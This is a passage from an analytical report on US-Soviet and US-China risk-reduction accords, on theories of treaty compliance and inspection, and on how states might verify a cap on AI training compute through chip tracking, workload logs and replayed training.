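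Winkler reports that the number and severity of incidents fell dramatically after 1972. He attributes much of the agreement's durability to the yearly reviews and to the use of naval attachés, rather than diplomats, for complaints. McKinney's main criticism is that Winkler interviewed almost every important American participant but used hardly any Russian sources. We therefore can't tell from Winkler's account whether Soviet officers also thought that conduct had improved, or whether they blamed the Americans for most of what went wrong.

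It is also hard to credit the agreement with the fall because relations were improving in general. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first arms limits at the same Moscow summit, and captains might have behaved better anyway. The years after 1979, when relations soured, help separate the two explanations. The most serious clash that McKinney describes from those years happened where the agreement did not apply. It covered the high seas, and in early 1988 the Reagan administration sent two warships through waters just off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. Soviet ships rammed both. One case cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that the rules had some influence of their own where they were in force.

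What happened next is the best evidence that the yearly reviews could change conduct. At that summer's meeting a Soviet admiral complained that such voyages were needlessly provocative. His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed, and afterwards recommended that the United States back off, which it did. In 1989 the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, which lets a foreign ship cross coastal waters if it does nothing threatening, and the United States stopped making a show of exercising it. The two governments had to make that bargain, but the complaint was first raised at the review, with an officer who thought it was fair.

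The accord has not prevented dangerous flying. An article by Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute lists several close Russian approaches after the first invasion of Ukraine. In February 2017 an attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, at a height of 300 feet and a speed of more than 500 knots. That November a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. The navies still held a review in July 2017, though some earlier reviews were several years apart. They had not settled their oldest dispute, which was whether to set a minimum distance. The Soviet side wanted one in 1972 but gave way to get an agreement, and a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining in 2016 that there wasn't one. The US Navy prefers to judge conduct by the general rules for avoiding collisions, so the two sides still meet to discuss violations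 without a shared measure of what counts as one.

### Launch notices

The risk reduction centres handle far more than notices of missile launches, so their message totals are easy to misread. Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, and Zhukov report that Washington and Moscow exchanged 1,800 messages in the first year and later more than 25,000 under New START alone. Most of these declared the number and location of weapons, which inspectors needed to know. Hammer reports that the American centre received over 1,000 Russian messages a year before March 2023. After Russia stopped sending New START data, officials expected the total to fall to less than a tenth of its 2019 level. Only the occasional launch notices continued, and these had always been a small part of the traffic.

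Notices of missile tests also nearly stopped, or seemed to. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, but his foreign ministry said the notices would continue. On 29 March the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, appeared to reverse this, saying, "There will be no notifications at all", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia Stops Sharing Missile Test Info with US, Opens Drills*. A day later he explained that he had meant notices under New START, and that Russia would keep to the separate 1988 agreement. ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023) reports that he would not say whether this covered every test that New START had required Russia to announce. In June he noted that the United States also intended to continue, TASS reported.

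If the two governments had required launch notices only in the larger treaty, the suspension would have covered that duty as well as the inspections. Russia might still have sent notices voluntarily, but a government finds it easier to keep an existing promise than to make a new concession during a war.

In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Ryabkov said that Moscow had notified the United States shortly beforehand, according to TASS's *Russia expects US to continue warning about ballistic missile launches as well*. The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, so the 1988 agreement apparently did not require this notice. Russia had an obvious reason to give it anyway, since American satellites would detect a large missile rising from Russian territory and Russia would not want the United States to mistake its target. The INF Treaty would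 have banned the weapon, but it had ended five years earlier.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. A month later the United States tested a Minuteman III intercontinental missile. B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) reports that Ryabkov, asked whether Washington had announced the test, replied that the 1988 agreement "is working". In August, after a Chinese missile test in the Pacific, 41 states urged all countries that launch long-range missiles to give at least 24 hours' notice, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unfounded but added that Russia and the United States already exchange such notices, as RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports.

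### Which agreements lasted

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Since 1963 | – |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | Since 1971 | – |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Since 1972 | – |
| Launch-notification agreement | Since 1988 | – |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Five-year term ran out |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a violation |
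| START | 1994–2009 | Fifteen-year term ran out |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023; term ran out |

Part of this contrast comes from how the agreements were drafted. SALT I, START and New START each had an end date, whereas the four risk-reduction accords either have no end date or renew automatically. The ABM and INF treaties are a fairer comparison because they were also meant to last indefinitely. Each lasted about thirty years, until the United States decided it was better off without the treaty. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences that the treaty forbade, and the INF Treaty in 2019 because it was no longer willing to observe a ban it believed Russia was breaking. The hotline, by contrast, has never required either government to give up a weapon it wanted.

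New START's limits more or less held for a time without on-site inspections. Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges for the treaty's last three years but said it would keep to the limits. The State Department found no large-scale activity above them, though Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that American officials reached this judgement from their own remote monitoring. It also explains that a quick build-up would have been difficult, because both countries had planned their new forces around the treaty's limits and putting extra warheads on submarines would take many months. A limit that both sides have built their forces around can therefore last a few years without inspectors, but this is little evidence of how long it would last once they began to plan without it.

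When New START lapsed, neither Russia nor the United States would formally commit to keeping the treaty's limits. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe them informally for another year. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but Washington gave no official answer before the treaty expired, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia's foreign minister then said that his country would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. RFE/RL reported that a senior State Department official told an audience in Washington he knew of no such arrangement. In the same few weeks, Moscow confirmed that launch notices were continuing as usual.

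But not every measure meant to reduce accidents has lasted. Pacific Forum's study describes two more ambitious plans by Washington and Moscow, for a joint centre to exchange data on launches and for a fuller system of notices before and after each launch. Both plans aimed to prevent accidents and limited no weapons, yet they failed amid distrust and quarrels over missile defence. The study concludes that narrow, clearly defined notification agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones do not.

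### The Norwegian rocket

In January 1995, Russia's early-warning system detected a research rocket launched from the coast of Norway. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, as they had before, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the defence ministry or the crews watching the screens. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases from which they could order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who recount the incident, consider it perhaps one of the closest calls there have been.

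The failure occurred inside the government that received the notice, and nobody had broken a promise. A Norwegian official checking compliance would have found that the scientists sent the notice on time and to the agreed address. Russian inspectors at the launch site would have confirmed that the rocket carried scientific instruments, but their report would have had to pass through the same ministries.

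Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it is fair to assume that the alarm would not have happened if Norway had sent its notice through Russia's risk reduction centre. This is plausible, because the centre belongs to the defence ministry and someone is always on duty. People at the American and Russian centres also test the line between them every two hours, so they would soon notice a broken connection. Still, someone at the Russian centre would have had to pass the notice on to the warning crews, and each handover adds a risk of failure. If a message changes hands four times and each handover works 95 percent of the time, it arrives only 81 percent of the time.

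Reliable notices can also make a missing one more alarming. Suppose that out of every 1,000 launches a government detects, 999 are harmless and one is an attack. Without notices, any given launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack. If the other side announces 99 percent of its harmless launches, about ten harmless launches and the one attack remain unannounced, so an unannounced launch has about a 1 in 11 chance of being an attack. These figures are invented, and a real warning crew would also consider how many missiles there were and where they were heading. But the example shows why a government that relies on notices has to take as much care over delivering them as over sending them.

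### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a good record of compliance may mean only that the promises were easy to keep. They were answering scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states generally keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. Those scholars attributed most breaches to unclear wording or a lack of administrative capacity, and held that discussion works better than sanctions.

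Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed the lesson drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She hears equally few mistakes at concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and in a district that has made no cuts, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra that rehearses less will choose easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken. Fearon's model of bargaining, two years later, had the same implication.

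A treaty's compliance record is hard to interpret without a measure of how much the treaty demands. Downs and colleagues propose *depth of cooperation*, the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if they had no agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, each country need only threaten to suspend cooperation for two rounds. Even the threat of permanent suspension can support a cut of only about 37 percent. A study of only the small cuts would therefore find excellent compliance and hardly any punishment, but this would not be good evidence that large cuts would fare the same.

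Parts of the Cold War record support the argument that governments kept these accords because the accords required little of them. The negotiators of the Incidents at Sea Agreement could agree only after the Soviet side dropped its proposal for fixed distances, which would have been a stricter rule for both navies. The Accidents Measures Agreement leaves the main judgement to the party that has the accident. Many governments now give launch notices under a looser international code with 145 subscribing states, so the practice cannot be very burdensome for most of them. The more demanding plans for a joint data centre were never carried out. Sixty years of compliance is therefore not a good reason to expect governments to keep deeper promises without inspection.

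Downs and colleagues limited their claim, though, to treaties that require states to reduce some harmful behaviour, such as tariffs or arms increases. They set coordination problems apart because these carry no great danger of exploitation. In the tariff example, an agreement that changes more also creates a stronger temptation to cheat, but an agreement that solves a coordination problem can change a great deal without anyone wanting to break it.

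In the game of two ships meeting head-on, captains who chose sides at random would match half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5. A rule to steer right raises the payoff to 3, and neither captain has a reason to break it. Parties can therefore comply perfectly with an unenforced treaty whether it has no effect or doubles their average payoff.

The hotline is the clearest real case of an accord that held without inspection and changed what governments did. Neither government could build the link alone. Before 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his urgent telegrams to a Western Union messenger and, as Ruhl recounts, could only pray that the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The agreement replaced this with a circuit that ran day and night, and after that neither government gained anything by letting it fail. Launch notices changed less, because mariners and pilots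 already received warnings of dangerous areas. But a missile officer would recognise and trust such a warning only if it came in an agreed format through a staffed centre.

The reply is weaker for the naval rules, because a captain may gain by breaking them. If conduct improved anyway, as Winkler found, the yearly meetings and the risk of retaliation must have helped. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is therefore the most interesting of the four for anyone who hopes to restrain behaviour without inspectors, though each navy could see what the other's ships had done.

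### Measuring wars that did not happen

Even a deep accord might not have prevented a war, and the absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the accords reduced the risk. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear war was 1 percent a year without the accords and half that with them. The chance of avoiding one for the 63 years since 1963 would be 53 percent without the accords and 73 percent with them. Someone who thought in 1963 that the accords were equally likely to halve the risk or leave it unchanged should now put the chance that they halved it at only 58 percent. Deterrence, luck and officers like Petrov could also explain why no nuclear war has occurred.

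Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the risk reduction centres prevented accidental escalation, though they believe that the centres helped. Ruhl makes a similar admission about hotlines, since most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know what would have happened without the hotlines. The episodes that become public are not a representative sample. Officials have reason to publicise a message that seems to have worked, and less reason to release one that the other side ignored or misunderstood. But the most valuable messages may be so sensitive that they stay classified longest, so the public record could understate the benefit as easily as exaggerate it.

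Most of the available evidence also comes from the American side. American officials have shown journalists the text they sent in September 2001, but we can't judge whether it mattered without knowing what Russian commanders thought American forces were doing before it arrived. The count of incidents at sea likewise rests largely on reports from American officers. Russian files on how commanders interpreted these messages and encounters would be better evidence of the accords' effect than another uneventful decade.

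## Why do limits on weapons and on AI call for inspection?

Unlike the risk-reduction accords, an arms limit takes away something a government may still want. States rarely agree to such limits, and the usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a state that means to comply could open its territory and prove it. They argue that states refuse to do so because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

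### Transparent enough and secure enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state (here called the builder) might develop a new weapon, and another (the monitor) watches for it. In each round they divide something worth 1, and each values the next round at *d* times this one, as in the detection formula given earlier. The builder can pay a cost *k* to work on the weapon in secret. With probability λ the work succeeds, and everyone then knows about it. If it does not succeed that round, the monitor notices the attempt with probability *q*. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or war, and *S* is the total saving. The builder will keep the deal if

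d[λ + q(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλ(W − V) − k.

Here *W* is what the builder can expect once it has the weapon, and *V* is what it can expect if the deal collapses before then. The left side is the saving, which the monitor can pass on as a reward, multiplied by the chance that the builder loses that reward by cheating. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the *transparency requirement*.

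Admitting inspectors raises q, but it may also help the monitor in a later conflict. If the monitor could expect *M* from starting a war or an arms race while the builder's doors are open, a deal with inspections must also meet a *security requirement*:

1 + dM − k + d[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 / (1 − d).

The right side is everything the two states can divide, now and later. The left side adds up the value of the present round, what the monitor could get by exploiting its new knowledge, and what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the left side is larger, no division will satisfy both states.

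For example, if d is 0.9, the total is 10. Without a deal, an arms race leaves the monitor with 5 and the builder with 3, so S is 2. Suppose the weapon would be worth 8 to the builder, working on it lowers the builder's payoff by 0.1 a round, and λ is 0.2. The monitor then has to notice at least 31 percent of attempts. If the builder could work faster, with λ at 0.3, the monitor would have to notice at least 56 percent.

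If satellites catch only 10 percent of attempts to cheat, the builder has to admit inspectors. A deal is still possible if what the inspectors learn would shift the payoffs of an arms race from 5 for the monitor and 3 for the builder to 6 and 2. But the inspectors must now catch 43 percent of attempts, because a builder that would do worse if the deal collapsed gains more from having the weapon. If the inspectors' knowledge would raise the monitor's payoff to 6.5, no deal can survive, however many attempts they catch.

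The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always support a deal, even over a decisive weapon. This seems to conflict with the earlier point that detection cannot deter a state whose breach would leave its victim unable to respond. Coe and Vaynman answer that a victim with perfect monitoring learns of the breach at once and responds exactly as it would have without a deal, so it has lost nothing by signing. That holds only if the victim's ability to respond has not declined since signing. A country that had broken up its AI training teams to comply with a cap might need a year to rebuild them.

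### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three rivalries that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Watching from outside was clearly not enough in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it kept hiding most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But inspections also posed a danger to the regime. The security service that concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hold a weapons programme. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors mostly at the palaces and the security service's sites, and Saddam and his officials discuss the danger to the regime on captured tapes.

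Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Washington took its obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off between transparency and security. Their evidence for Saddam's fears is good, but their conclusion also depends on Washington having wanted him gone mainly because of the weapons.

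Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one "from one source or another". An aircraft factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, as they had in Germany after 1919, but Britain did not want anyone to see how few arms it had, because France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The Americans feared that the Japanese would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

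During the Cold War, most of the limits the superpowers agreed on covered arms that each could monitor from outside. A 1951 CIA report had already noted that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would disclose more American secrets. The INF Treaty was an exception because its missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but it later decided that it could not accept them at its own plants. The two governments settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' objections to inspection protected bureaucratic waste and incompetence more than military strength.

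The INF talks are the best evidence for the model, since the same two states failed to limit the same missiles until they redesigned the inspections. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between the two rounds of talks, and he wanted agreements more than his predecessors had.

### Three inspections or seven

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and they could also use those visits to spy.

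Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist's calculation. Calculation could not have settled the matter, because each government had to decide how much doubt it would accept. Suppose that 100 tremors a year looked suspicious and that five of them were secret tests. Inspectors choosing at random would find at least one test 14 percent of the time with three visits and 31 percent of the time with seven. Even three visits would deter a government with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where an 11 percent chance was enough. But a senator who thought one secret test intolerable would reject both three visits and seven.

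The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect without visiting the other, but it did not ban underground tests. The negotiators had disagreed about other things, including inspection procedures, so a compromise on five visits might not have produced a full ban.

### Limits that nobody inspected

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. The convention allowed other parties to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

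Coe and Vaynman's model implies that governments would not have agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, since nobody could verify compliance from outside and the parties agreed on no access for inspectors. The United States could sign it because it had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, thinking them of little military use, and so gave up nothing it still wanted. The treaty did not deter the Soviet Union, which did want such weapons. It is harder to say whether inspectors would have stopped the Soviet programme. Iraq hid most of its biological programme from inspectors who had far more access than the Soviet Union would ever have allowed.

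Governments do not always apply the strictest checks to the most dangerous weapons. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used data on 31 agreements to score verification rules from 0 to 100. They gave START 58.69 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but a gap this large would remain under most other weights. They attribute the gap largely to politics, since Washington and Moscow each wanted strict checks on the other and could insist on them, while agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks.

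SALT I is an easier case, because each side could count the other's missile silos from space. An attempt to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I's success. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives more weight to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same pads, so American satellites could locate a site but not show its purpose. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in underground silos at remote ranges, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. American intelligence could then tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Limits may therefore become easier to verify because the technology changes, even if monitoring does not.

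The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 had no verification. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take other short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Between them they withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty. By then the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Soviet Union was breaking up. American short-range weapons in Germany had lost their purpose, and both presidents worried about who might get hold of Soviet ones. American officials later doubted that Russia had carried out all its cuts, but they had no agreed way to find out. The initiatives show that rivals can make deep cuts without inspectors when neither much wants the weapons any more, but the United States and China both want advanced AI.

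### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe try to predict which technologies states can limit. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely a technology has spread through armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, a monitor needs closer access. If the technology is widespread, closer access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies, some in more than one period.

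| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits with various kinds of checking | Warships and aircraft: limits checked from outside or by restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: no agreed limits |

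A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only someone inside can tell which it is doing. Governments let international inspectors in because they can learn little about tanks or aircraft from a nuclear plant. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspections for industrial espionage, but they raised no concern about military secrets beyond the nuclear industry.

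Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle listed as a banned weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about satellites that American forces depended on.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult to control, and call the obstacles insurmountable. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and a government that showed its code to a rival might reveal the workings of many other systems. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, although a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. Their prediction is an extrapolation because AI was not one of their cases, and only five cases fall in the worst category.

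A limit on training compute might also avoid part of the problem, because the monitor would only have to count calculations, not know what a model is for. Calculations on this scale need large buildings full of specialised chips. Daley places such computing between missile silos and biotechnology because it is large and physical, like silos, but the same machines may serve shops, laboratories and intelligence agencies.

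### What a monitor of training compute would have to see

If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, that limit would be much easier to check than a direct limit on dangerous abilities, even though the direct limit would seem more sensible. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm, and nothing comparable yet shows in advance what harm an AI system might do.

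Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the monitor two tasks: confirming that declared computing was what the owner said it was, and confirming that no large amount of computing went undeclared.

The search for undeclared computing begins with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they use, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, though they would need the same access to China's growing chip industry. Older chips are harder to locate. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for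 only 15 percent. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so an intelligence agency would probably do better.

Satellites can find large data centres, which analysts recognise mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings of that size to check. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding data centres to be the first monitoring task to become impossible as the threshold falls.

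Once the monitor knows where the chips are, it has to learn what they are doing, since most of them can train a model or serve customers. Power use and network traffic offer clues. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours an international halt to advanced AI, explains that large training runs need very fast links between chips. If a data centre let the monitor measure sample jobs, the monitor could learn what permitted work looks like from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the same idea to measurements of the electric current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 chip. Measuring one chip in a cooperative laboratory is much easier than monitoring a hall full of them that belongs to a rival government.

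The owner can also keep a log. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record the type of every job and the number of chip-hours it used. They think that basic logs would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. This estimate rests on argument and applies to companies, and no government has tried the scheme on another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record the data passing in and out of a cluster of chips so that inspectors could compare it with the log.

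Inspectors could then test the log by repeating some of the training. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records which data it used between them. The inspectors start from one snapshot, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the next snapshot. If the developer had misdescribed 5 percent of the segments between snapshots, repeating 60 segments chosen at random would expose at least one false description about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors would work on a neutral computer that both sides trust, because either side might otherwise copy the model or tamper with the result.

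The comparison is harder in practice, because a heavily optimised training system may not give exactly the same numbers twice. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a method that tolerates small, innocent differences. *Zero-knowledge proofs* avoid the need to hand anything over, because they prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), they require no trust in anyone's hardware, but the amount of computation they need is still the main obstacle.

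Other methods are available now. MIRI notes that inspectors could visit data centres and count chips almost at once if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage, though they cannot say how well these would work against a state determined to conceal a violation. They judge that it will probably remain possible to bypass security features in chips and monitoring devices attached to them until research has advanced considerably.

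A monitor that cannot tell what chips are doing can at least confirm that they are switched off. This would be reliable but very expensive, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones.

### A cap that loosens every year

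Even perfect monitoring of training compute would not keep capability constant, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given level of ability takes about six times less training compute each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the reduction at between 16 and 60 times, against about three in earlier work. A commenter on its forum version objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Leaving these out would bring the estimate closer to the earlier ones.

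The differences matter a great deal for a treaty. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how long the same chips would take to produce an equally capable model in later years if each rate of progress continued.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
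|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 6 times | 48 days | 8 days | 1.3 days |
| 16 times | 18 days | 1.1 days | Under 2 hours |

Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last three years. But even at the slowest rate, governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady. Each reduction would extend the agreement to smaller sites, which satellites are least able to find.

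The cap in this example may already be too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the models the American company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been higher. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the most powerful models may have used more. Still, a treaty written a year ago around public estimates might have failed to cover several frontier models.

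Other measures also have problems. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the rival company OpenAI, that developers adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss follows ability more closely than compute does because it reflects better methods as well as bigger machines. But it doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, and a foreign inspector would need access to the model to confirm the figure. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, without a new training run to monitor.

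Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. In their example, the share falls from 66 to 20 percent. This would slow the search for better methods as well as the largest training runs, but the monitor would have to judge the purpose of each computing job, and it is hard to tell one use from another.

### Better monitoring exposes more

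Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder as well as easier, because the analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal other information in the same data. A rival might use a series of reports on chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or records of breakdowns to judge how reliable a country's computers would be in an emergency. It could also store the data and study it again years later with better AI, so the state under inspection has to guard against methods that do not exist yet.

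Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, leaving its rival unsure about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis raises both q and M, and a deal becomes less likely if M rises faster. Daley offers no measurements to show that M would rise faster, and whether it does probably depends on the method. A count of chips at a commercial data centre reveals much less than a record of everything the chips did, especially if the military keeps its own computing elsewhere.

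The main reply is that inspectors can check compliance without seeing everything. The sensor at the INF factory gate could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. Zero-knowledge proofs and jointly trusted computers could similarly confirm that a training run stayed below the cap without revealing the model or its data. Monitoring also does not have to be perfect to deter cheating.

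Daley accepts part of this reply. He wants monitoring channels designed so that the inspected state can verify what they collect and pass on, and he cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. But nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could measure and reduce leakage against a hostile state, and no such design restricts what intelligence agencies piece together from other sources. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent body could hold the data and report only whether each side had complied. This would require that neither side could penetrate the body, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives reason to doubt that.

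If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other side learns of the violation too late to stop it. Daley therefore wants checks during training, with consequences agreed in advance. He proposes that scientists from both countries start testing such methods before their governments negotiate, as an international group of seismologists did for a ban on all nuclear tests. That group worked for two decades, and Daley thinks an AI counterpart would have to move much faster.

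## How have hotlines and notices worked between the United States and China?

The United States and China have copied most of the Soviet-American arrangements, with less success. Neither government has renounced any of them, but China has repeatedly refused calls and cancelled meetings, often when the two militaries had the most to discuss. An arrangement that worked between Washington and Moscow may therefore fail between Washington and Beijing, even if the text is almost the same.

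| Instrument | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | 1998 | Connect the two presidents directly |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Hold yearly talks between the defence ministries on safety at sea |
| Defence Telephone Link | 2008 | Connect senior defence officials |
| Rules of behaviour for air and maritime encounters | 2014 | Keep ships and, from 2015, aircraft from endangering each other |

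None of the four provides for inspectors. Winkler, the historian of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, advised the American delegation on the maritime agreement and describes its origins in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The Americans borrowed many of the 1972 provisions but kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because they did not want to suggest a cold war with China. They also left out the signals American and Soviet captains used to tell each other their intentions. Twenty-one Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, reconfirmed a shared set of signals in 2014. The rules the two defence ministers signed that November repeat the 1972 ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns or radars at the other side.

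### Calls answered and unanswered

The leaders' hotline failed in an early crisis. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for about a week.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed at a Chinese airfield without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew China's military leaders, yet about twelve hours passed before a Chinese official met him. Each government blamed the other's pilot. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the maritime agreement until September.

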